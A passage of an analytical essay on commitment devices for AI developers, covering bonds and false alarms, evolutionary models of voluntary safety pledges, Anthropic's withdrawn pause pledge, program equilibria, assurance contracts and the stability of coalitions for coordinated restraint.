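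Damages for breach of contract would often be too small. When A races alone, B gets 2 instead of 6, so a court that compensated B would award 4. If B can prove only one breach in four, A's expected damages are 1, which is less than the 2 it gains by racing. The developers can't simply write a larger sum into the contract, because American and English courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Antitrust law could also make the whole contract void.

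Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983), which is about trade between companies, describes an exchange of hostages in which each side gives the other control of something it would hate to lose. The holder might invent a pretext to keep the hostage, so a good one is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. A developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be a bad hostage, because a rival would want to keep them. The cross-licences described earlier would work better. Each developer could cancel its rival's licence after a breach, but would lose its own if it cancelled without cause.

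Charters and boards constrain executives more than companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The board had complained about his candour, and nobody had asked for a pause in AI development. Even so, a board with full legal power over its chief executive could not uphold its decision once staff and investors opposed it.

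Outside evaluators currently have no veto over AI companies' decisions. *Who Can Say No?* proposes giving one to a third-party supervisor inside each company, who could block training runs above a set amount of compute, releases above a set level of capability, and autonomous agents operating outside a closed environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund for these supervisors, and no company could dismiss its own. This would require a contract but no new law. It would also require supervisors who are willing to use their veto. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had wide powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

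Reputation is the easiest commitment device to set up, and every public promise puts some of it at stake. But nobody knows in advance how much reputation a developer will lose by breaking a promise.

### How large a bond has to be

Suppose each developer deposits a bond of size *B* and forfeits it if the evaluator reports a breach. The evaluator reports a developer that raced with probability *p*, and wrongly reports one that complied with probability *q*. If its rival complies, a developer expects 6 − *qB* from complying and 8 − *pB* from racing. The bond deters it when

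(*p* − *q*)*B* > 2.

False alarms limit how large the bond can be, because an honest developer also expects to lose *qB*. Joining is at least as good as mutual racing only when 6 − *qB* ≥ 3, or

*qB* ≤ 3.

With *p* at 0.25 and *q* at 0.05, the bond has to lie between 10 and 60. Other values give different limits:

| Chance of reporting a real breach | Chance of a false alarm | Bond must exceed | Bond can be at most |
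|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 13.3 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 40 | 15 |

No bond works in the last two rows. In general, a workable bond exists only if *q* is less than 60 percent of *p*. An evaluator that often accuses honest developers can therefore make an agreement unworkable even if it also catches many cheats, and a larger penalty doesn't help.

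The deposit in the first section, which a developer forfeited only for racing alone, produced a stag hunt. If a developer instead forfeits its bond for any racing, a large enough bond also deters it from racing when its rival races. In that case it expects 2 − *qB* from restraint and 3 − *pB* from racing, so restraint is better once (*p* − *q*)*B* exceeds 1. Any bond that deters a developer from racing alone also deters it from joining a race. However, a developer that posted its bond first would be stuck with restraint while its rival raced, so both should post at the same time.

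With the evaluator in the first example, the bond has to be more than five times the gain from cheating, so a company that could gain $2 billion by cheating would have to deposit more than $10 billion. It would be hard to persuade any board to accept a bond near the upper limit, since an honest company would have a 5 percent chance of losing nearly twenty times what it gains from the agreement compared with mutual racing. Spending money on a better evaluator reduces the required deposit. Doubling *p* to 0.5 cuts the minimum in this example from $10 billion to $4.4 billion.

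Paying forfeited bonds to the rival would remove the upper limit, at least on average. Each honest developer would then expect to receive as much from false alarms about its rival as it lost from false alarms about itself. The condition for deterrence would stay the same.

A bond also does little when a developer would rather not join. Suppose the developer expects its rival to restrain itself half the time even without an agreement. The earlier formula then gives an outside option of 5.5, so the developer would accept an expected loss from false alarms of at most 0.5. With *q* at 0.05, the bond can be at most 10, which is just too small to deter anyone.

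### Penalties only for those who pledged

The bond calculation assumes that restraint is worthwhile. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, allow that it may not be, and ask whether penalties should then apply to all developers or only to those who have promised to be safe.

In this model, which uses evolutionary game theory, players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best strategy. Pairs drawn from a population of 100 developers race through about 100 steps of development towards a prize worth 10,000. Each round, they share a market income of 4 in proportion to their speed. Safe development costs 1 per round and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves at speed *s*, which is 1.5 in the main example, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose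 everything.

The prize is so large that the market income hardly matters. Two unsafe developers finish *s* = 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent. Because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe rival, unsafe development tends to spread when the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they end up unsafe.

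*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier version in which safe developers can punish any unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but lose some speed themselves. Punishment reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone, and safety can prevail throughout the zone if punishers are willing to bring both sides to a standstill. Below 33 percent, however, penalties that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little suppress fast development that would have left both developers better off. Rewarding safe rivals avoids this problem but usually reduces unsafe development less in the dilemma zone.

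Two of the milder responses tested made no difference. In the first, a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. Retaliation of this kind helped in the repeated games above, but here an unsafe rival soon wins the prize and has little to fear from later rounds. The second took away an unsafe developer's income for any round in which it was caught. A fine based on current revenue is therefore a poor deterrent when the prize for winning is thousands of times larger.

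The voluntary version lets developers choose whether to pledge. There are five strategies:

- Pledge, develop safely if the rival also pledges, and punish a rival that breaks its pledge.
- Pledge and develop safely on the same condition, but leave the punishing to others.
- Pledge, then develop unsafely anyway.
- Refuse to pledge and develop unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge but develop safely.

Penalties fall only on developers that pledge and then cheat. Those that openly refuse to pledge can take risks without punishment.

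| Risk of disaster | No penalties | Penalties for every unsafe developer | Penalties only for pledgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Often safe, if penalties are cheap and strong | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safer, but often still unsafe if penalties are inefficient | Safer still over much of the zone |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The last column is the best in every row by the model's standard. Within the dilemma zone, the advantage is mostly at the lower end. At a risk of 60 percent, pledges reduce unsafe development for most penalty strengths, while at 75 percent, safe development prevails with or without pledges. The pattern is similar when an outside institution imposes the penalties.

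Punishing only developers who break a pledge, and not those who refuse to make one, makes the dilemma zone safer because pledgers develop unsafely against anyone who has not pledged. A developer that refuses has to race and cannot exploit the others' safety, so refusing has a low payoff. The result depends as much on the promise to develop safely only with other pledgers as on the penalty. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledge and cheat.

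*Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, by Han, Santos and colleagues, argues for this design on practical grounds. There is usually too little data about a new technology to know which row of the table applies, so a penalty for everyone may well be applied in the wrong case.

Several of the model's assumptions make pledges look better than they would be in practice. Punishers see every unsafe act by the next round and never accuse an honest developer, so *q* is zero. The model leaves out the outside institution's costs. It also assumes that developers can make their pledges binding by contract, which competitors who want to slow down may find difficult. Finally, it uses a population of imitators, which only roughly represents a handful of companies with lawyers and strategists.

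A more serious problem is that a disaster in this model harms only the developer that caused it. The claim that unsafe development is best below a 33 percent risk therefore ignores harm to outsiders. If each disaster harmed outsiders as much as the developer, the threshold would fall to about 17 percent, and greater harm to outsiders would lower it further. For risks to the whole public, the freedom to refuse is much harder to defend than Han and colleagues suggest, although their finding about how pledges work in the dilemma zone still holds.

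### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Little except reputation bound Anthropic to the best-known pledge by a single developer. In September 2023, the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with levels of safeguards. Anthropic (2023) called it a public commitment, though one that "will evolve over time". The company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic described this pledge as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate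 safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always let the company loosen its rules in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how those circumstances broadened. The first version allowed it only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen its rules if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

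On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and said it would still delay development in some situations that depend on its rivals. It replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that Anthropic (2026) described in its announcement as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In Schelling's terms, the goals are statements of intent with some reputation at stake.

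As the payoff table would suggest, Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this had not happened yet. The announcement also said that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

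People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it did not. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might do so if others did not follow, but admits that it was easy to get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Odysseus, Anthropic could release itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect some of the directors but cannot veto changes to the policy.

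The critics object to what Anthropic led people to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying explicitly that the policy was a firm commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any lab worthless. Karnofsky is right about the text of the policy. But a pledge influences rivals and officials by shaping what they expect the company to do, and Anthropic benefited from the impression that it had made a firm commitment and did little to correct it.

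The reputational penalty was real but too small to prevent the withdrawal. Anthropic's leaders must have expected to lose less by withdrawing the pledge than by keeping it. Other developers also bore part of the damage, because their promises now sound less believable even though they had not changed them. This weakens reputation as a commitment device for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund point out another weakness in the old policy. Anthropic itself decided when a model had crossed a threshold, and it had a reason to avoid that finding, which would have led to expensive safeguards or a pause. A bond would have the same weakness if the developer that posted it were also the evaluator.

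### When flexibility is worth having

Flexible pledges can still change what a company does. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build better filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the corresponding level of safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. But Anthropic could adopt these safeguards and stay at the frontier, and it dropped the part of its policy that might have made it fall behind.

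There is a good argument against making such a pledge rigid. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before it ended. In the bond calculation, *p* and *q* are then close together, so no penalty will work, however large. Some of the required safeguards may also not exist. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

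Williams and Freund consider three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the pledge and pause when it required a pause, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the pledge but use the escape clause, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own models added little to the danger. The third was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. They were unhappy about the change at first but came to think the third option was best, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They add that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act, while a report that admits to high risk but defends a release won't have the same effect.

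That seems a fair judgment of a company acting alone, but it doesn't follow that the company should control every revision. Anthropic has given up some of this control. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. But the board could abolish this rule after only consulting the trust. If any weakening of the policy required the trust's consent or several months' public notice, the company could still correct mistakes but would find it harder to abandon a promise when keeping it became difficult.

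Developers can also attach firm penalties to commitments that are easy to check. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. An outsider can verify these commitments with few false alarms, so even a modest bond would work. Such commitments don't guarantee restraint, as the earlier discussion of safety spending showed. They are most useful for protecting what restraint depends on, such as an evaluator's access to the company.

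### Contracts that commit a developer to speed

A commitment device can also discourage restraint. A long-term compute contract, for example, requires the buyer to keep paying during a slowdown. Suppose idle chips cost each developer 1, but only when it restrains itself. Mutual restraint is then worth 5 instead of 6, and racing alone gains 3 instead of 2. With the same evaluator as before, the bond has to be between 15 and 40 instead of between 10 and 60. If idle chips cost 2, the lower and upper limits are both 20, so no bond works.

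Investors may add to this pressure. *Who Can Say No?* notes that Anthropic had enormous compute agreements and was preparing to list its shares on the stock market in October 2026. It argues that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. This claim goes further than the evidence. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks that autumn with those agreements in force, and its published reasons for dropping the pause pledge concern rivals, regulation and technical difficulty, not investors. However, a company would be unlikely to publicize pressure from investors, and a six-week delay costs far less than an open-ended pause.

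The terms of these contracts matter more than their size. A developer could ask its suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries, or to resell the capacity, during a slowdown that its main rivals had joined. Suppliers would charge for this, and might refuse if all their largest customers could postpone at once. But the less idle chips cost, the smaller the bond the developers need, and the right is much cheaper to negotiate before signing a contract than afterwards.

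## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause mainly because keeping it would have held the company back while its rivals carried on. A conditional commitment avoids this problem because it binds a developer to restraint only if named rivals restrain themselves too. In theory, such commitments can produce mutual restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

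### Two identical rules

Suppose A and B each submit a written rule to a neutral computer, which compares the two rules and makes each developer act as its own rule prescribes. B submits this rule: "Restrain if and only if the other developer has submitted this same rule. Otherwise, race." With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on what A submits:

| A's rule | What happens | A gets | B gets |
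|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule as B's | Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| Always race | Both race | 3 | 3 |
| Always restrain | A restrains, B races | 2 | 8 |

If A submits any rule other than B's own, B races and A gets at most 3. A would still prefer to race while B restrains itself, which would give it 8, but no rule A could submit brings that about. B is in the same position, so neither gains by changing its rule.

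Tennenholtz (2004) named this kind of solution in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose computer programs instead of actions. It relies on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The same method works for any number of players. They all submit the same program text, which lists what each should do and how the rest should respond if one player submits something different.

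Submitting the matching rule is also safe. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring the tough one. Likewise, if A and B can submit only the three rules in the table, the matching rule is never worse than the other two. Against a rival that always races, a developer that submits the matching rule gets 3, the same as it would get by racing. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a developer that restrained itself risked getting 2.

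But mutual racing is still an equilibrium. If B submits "always race", A can get at most 3, whatever it submits. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when played by programs that ignore one another.

### Agreeing on the text

Tennenholtz proved that programs can also sustain any other result the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could get if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the running example, that minimum is 3. Economists call such results folk theorems. The best-known ones are about patient players in repeated games, but this one requires neither patience nor repetition.

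This freedom creates a bargaining problem. Suppose A proposes a rule under which B always restrains itself while A races half the time, decided by a coin toss. A would average 7 and B 4, which is still more than B would get if both raced. If A submits this rule and B submits the equal rule, the texts differ, so both race and each gets 3. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that most research on program games studies the equilibria and neglects failures to coordinate on one of them.

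Once the rules are binding, the developers only have to settle on the same text, so talking helps, although it was useless in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, which is unlikely if they can't talk and fairly likely if they can.

Kalai and colleagues also extend the theorem to outcomes that require the players to randomize together. Suppose developers A and B agree that only one of them may do a large training run this year. Each could put the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. A gets the run if the numbers match, and B gets it if they don't. Either developer can guarantee itself even odds by picking its number at random, so they don't need a trusted mediator to toss a coin.

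### Visible, binding and free of circles

Conditional promises can contradict each other. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The same contradiction would arise if two AI developers each promised to stay a month behind the other.

Conditional promises can also leave the outcome undetermined. If A and B each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their word whether both show restraint or both race. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment depend on the rival's commitment rather than on the resulting action. "We will restrain ourselves if you do" leaves both developers waiting, whereas "We will restrain ourselves from 1 April if you have signed this same text by 1 March" has a definite result.

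Each developer must also be able to see the other's real rule. Suppose A shows B the matching rule but secretly follows "always race", and B detects the deception with probability *t*. A's expected payoff is 3*t* + 8(1 − *t*), or 8 − 5*t*, which exceeds the honest payoff of 6 unless *t* is at least 0.4. Research on agents who act for others supports the worry about hidden rules, though not unanimously. Kalai and colleagues cite one analysis in which unobserved instructions to an agent can't really change the outcome of a game, and another in which they can, under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

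Exact matching can prevent cooperation even when two texts differ only in how they are written. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs with the same purpose, one written in C++ and the other in Python, which both defect because their texts differ. Companies that each wrote their own safety policy would fail the test in the same way, even if the policies required identical behaviour. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponents' programs to see what they would do, and so respond the same way to two programs that act alike. Companies can't be run like programs, but they can adopt a common text or appoint someone to decide whether two policies are equivalent.

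The theory differs most from practice in requiring that commitments bind. Tennenholtz assumes that the players carry out whatever their programs select, but a company's executives can sign the matching rule, watch the rival restrain itself as agreed, and then race anyway for a payoff of 8. A condition determines when a developer's obligation begins, but the agreement still needs the detection and penalties described earlier to make the developer meet it.

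Conditional disclosure can make it easier to obtain the information needed to detect violations. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends commitment games with devices that disclose a player's private information only if the other players' commitments meet a condition, and it shows when these devices allow fully efficient cooperation. A developer could similarly agree to open its training records to an evaluator only if its rival did the same, so that neither would be exposed alone.

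### Waiting for enough signatures

An assurance contract binds its signatories only once enough of them have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. The equivalent in a treaty or an industry agreement is a minimum-participation clause.

Suppose developers A and B can sign a contract that requires restraint only if both sign, and suppose both race otherwise. A gets 6 if both sign and 3 if either refuses. Signing can't hurt A, but it helps only if B signs too, so the contract may remain unsigned.

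The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in 2023 called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months, but it was not a contract that released a lab if the others carried on. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the labs' doubts that others would follow. That is plausible, but a lab that preferred to race would not have paused either.

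With more developers, someone has to choose the minimum number of signatories. Suppose there are five developers, and restraint lowers a developer's own payoff by 4 but reduces the shared risk enough to raise the payoff of all five, including its own, by 2 each. Compared with a race, a developer that restrains itself alone is worse off by 2, while if all five restrain themselves, each is better off by 6. Suppose also that each developer has a 90 percent chance of being able to sign, since a board or a government might forbid it.

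| Signatures required | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Chance that enough can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| 5 | 6 | No outsiders | 59% |

The payoffs are for an agreement with exactly the required number of signatories. If it requires three and three have signed, a fourth developer would get 4 by signing and 6 by staying out, so it stays out. Every developer would like to be one of the two that don't sign. Requiring all five to sign prevents this, because any refusal cancels the agreement and leaves the refuser with 0. But this requirement also gives each developer a veto, and the agreement fails about two times in five because someone can't sign.

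A developer that could sign may still hold out for a better deal. Once four have signed an agreement that needs five, the fifth can demand payment, since its refusal would leave the others worse off by 24 in total. States faced a similar problem with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which could take effect only after at least 55 of them had ratified it, including industrialized countries that produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified only after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

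AI developers could copy Kyoto's second threshold by counting signatories' share of compute as well as their number. This would stop an agreement from taking effect when several small companies have joined but the largest has not. It would also strengthen the largest company's veto, so the threshold should be low enough for the agreement to survive the loss of any one developer, unless that developer could defeat the agreement's purpose by racing alone.

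The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to get people to sign first. In his dominant assurance contract (1998), a sponsor pays everyone who signed if the contract falls short of its threshold. Suppose a foundation promises 1 to a developer that signs when its rival refuses:

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs an ordinary assurance contract | 6 | 3 |
| A signs a dominant assurance contract | 6 | 4 |
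| A refuses | 3 | 3 |

A now does better by signing, whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. Both sign, and the foundation pays nothing. It could charge each developer a fee of 1 when the contract succeeds, because each would still get 5, which is more than 3.

The payment only has to exceed the cost of signing, so it could be small next to the sums these companies handle. But it reliably gives developers a reason to sign only if the contract needs every signature. In the five-developer example with a minimum of three, a developer that knows three others have signed still prefers the payoff of 6 it gets by staying out, and the payment doesn't change this because the contract has already succeeded. A developer that doesn't intend to restrain itself might also sign just to collect the money, if it was sure a rival would refuse.

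### What developers have put in writing

Several texts from AI companies and researchers make one developer's restraint depend on another developer.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains what people call the assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

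In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. Work would resume only after researchers have investigated and met certain safety thresholds. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the four versions of their proposal, which differ in who commits to what.

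Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

The fourth text is Altman's September 2026 pledge to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators by giving outsiders "employee-like access" (quoted in Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

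| Commitment | What triggers it | Who judges the trigger | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist clause | A suitable rival comes close to AGI first | Nobody named, so in practice OpenAI | Damage to reputation |
| Voluntary pausing | A model fails its tests | Each developer | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A developer reports a failed test to the others | A third party that runs the tests | A contract claim, if the contract is lawful |
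| Mutual auditor | The auditor reports a failed test | One auditor, under a separate contract with each developer | A contract claim by the auditor |
| Pausing requirements | Whatever the law specifies | Whoever the law names | Legal penalties |
| Anthropic's conditional halt | Rivals near the frontier verifiably slow down | Nobody named | Damage to reputation at most |
| Altman's matching pledge | Anthropic's commitment, which it had already made | Nobody named | Damage to reputation |

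The assist clause addresses a real difficulty, which is that a leader close to AGI risks being overtaken if it slows down. But the leader could rely on OpenAI to help instead of overtaking it only if it knew that OpenAI considered it suitable, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to find fault with a company that is about to beat it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. Felstead notes that people may worry about OpenAI changing its criteria, but that there are no fixed criteria to change. The clause is also one-sided, since the leader promises nothing in return.

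It is no longer clear whether OpenAI stands by the clause. In April, Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles* and wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not specify what would trigger this collaboration, and he reserved the right to change the principles, promising to be open about when and why. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival, but the Charter was still on the company's website in late June. A leading developer would be unwise to slow down in reliance on such an uncertain promise.

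Coordinated pausing has the clearest trigger of the four, and it gives developers a reason to report failures honestly. Suppose A's model fails a test while B is racing. A gets 2 if it reports the failure and pauses alone, and 3 if it conceals the failure and continues. If a report makes both developers pause, A gets 6 by reporting and still only 3 by concealing. But B then gets 6 instead of 8 because of someone else's test result. B will reasonably suspect a trailing rival of reporting a failure in order to stop the leader, so the tester should be independent. The mutual auditor looks like the best of the voluntary versions, because one auditor can apply the same tests to every developer and notify them all at the same time. Its legal position is uncertain, though somewhat better than that of a direct agreement between rivals.

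The tests remain a weak point because their results can leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous or safe, as Anthropic found with biology. The developers would also have to agree in advance on which models count as similar to the one that failed.

Anthropic's statement is weaker than it first appears, because "we expect that we would" is only a prediction about the company's own behaviour. Anthropic could carry on racing without breaking a promise. The condition also depends on what rivals do, not on what they have committed to do. If every frontier company published the same sentence, they could all keep racing without making it false, each waiting for the others to slow down first.

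Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It didn't say which labs count as near the frontier, or whether one lab's refusal would release the others from the pause. A single Chinese or American company could therefore block the pause by refusing to join.

Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who adjudicates, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A commentary from the National University of Singapore replied that the company had left all three questions unanswered, and that a pause without exit criteria is only a deferral. The criticism is fair, although Anthropic presented its statement as a starting point for research and talks.

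The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states and companies would have strong reasons to defect from a pause, and that even if others reliably detected this, they could not enforce the agreement against a powerful government. This is a serious problem for a worldwide pause, but less so for an agreement between companies, because a company that defected could forfeit a bond or lose access to a rival's technology without anyone having to coerce a state.

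Anthropic had already committed itself regardless of what its rivals did, so Altman's pledge to match it was not circular, and OpenAI's first evaluators signed up about nine weeks later. But nobody had defined what would count as a match. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

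Anthropic could do little about the shortfall. Its promise was unconditional, so it could not withhold access in response, and withdrawing its evaluators would have damaged its credibility. An unconditional first step is a good way to get a rival to reciprocate, but it gives the developer that takes it no leverage over how well the rival does so.

### Writing conditions that developers can meet

A vague trigger can cause conflict even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a danger threshold has been crossed, and developers A and B, judging separately, each have an independent 80 percent chance of recognizing it. In 32 percent of cases, one pauses and the other doesn't. The one that paused will suspect a breach and may retaliate against a rival that only read the evidence differently. If a single judge decides for both, they will pause at the same time, though possibly too late.

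Developers have not yet agreed on who should judge whether a trigger has been met. Business Today reported in September that three leading companies were in talks and working on an industry standards body, which Altman reportedly wanted to set up without waiting for the US government to lead. Such a body could act as the judge, provided that no member could overrule it.

Conditions that need constant confirmation are fragile too. Suppose two developers pause, and an evaluator checks each month that each is complying. Both comply fully, but records sometimes arrive late or a data centre is hard to inspect, so the evaluator has only a 95 percent chance of confirming each developer's compliance in a given month. If one missing confirmation releases both developers, the pause has a 29 percent chance of lasting a year. With five developers, the chance is below 5 percent. A missing confirmation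 should therefore lead to a closer inspection within a fixed time, and release the others only if the developer refuses or fails that inspection. The time allowed has to leave rivals able to respond to a real breach.

Commitments that depend on rivals should use conditions an evaluator can verify, such as whether a named company has signed a text, posted a bond, declared its computing clusters or kept a particular training run below an agreed size. They should leave out conditions that nobody can verify, such as a rival being "value-aligned", or that nobody can verify yet, such as every lab in the world having stopped. An agreement built on verifiable conditions would cover less than a general promise to slow down, and a cheat could look for ways around it, but its members would at least know whether it was in force.

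To stop everyone from waiting for someone else to commit first, a developer can divide its offer in two. It might delay its next model by six weeks whatever its rivals do, and promise a further six weeks if two named rivals sign the same text by a given date. The first delay shows that the developer is willing to accept a disadvantage. The second gives its rivals a reason to sign, because it happens only if they do.

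## How many developers must join, and what outsiders do

A developer that ties its restraint to two named rivals still has to consider the developers it didn't name. They benefit from the lower risk without slowing down, and they may win customers from the companies that do slow down. If staying out is advantageous enough, hardly any developers will join.

### When nobody wants to join or leave

Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving it and no outsider would gain by joining. The test goes back to *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which studied a cartel that keeps prices high while other firms sell as much as they like at those prices. With a finite number of firms that all have the same costs, a stable cartel always exists, but the outsiders get a disproportionate share of the gains. *Self-Enforcing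 International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied the same problem in environmental treaties, which also lack an outside enforcer.

Suppose there are eight identical developers. A developer that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 2. If only one developer restrains itself, it therefore has a net loss of 3. If *k* developers restrain themselves, each of them gets 2*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*k*.

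| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 33 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 77 |
| 8 | 11 | No outsiders | 88 |

Suppose also that the members always do what is best for them as a group. With only two members, both would lose by restraining themselves, so they race. If one of three members leaves, the other two race and the leaver gets 0 instead of 1, so all three stay. A fourth developer would get 3 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it stays out. The stable coalition therefore has three members, and the five outsiders get 30 of the total gain of 33. Full membership would give everyone 11, but any one of the eight could then leave and get 14.

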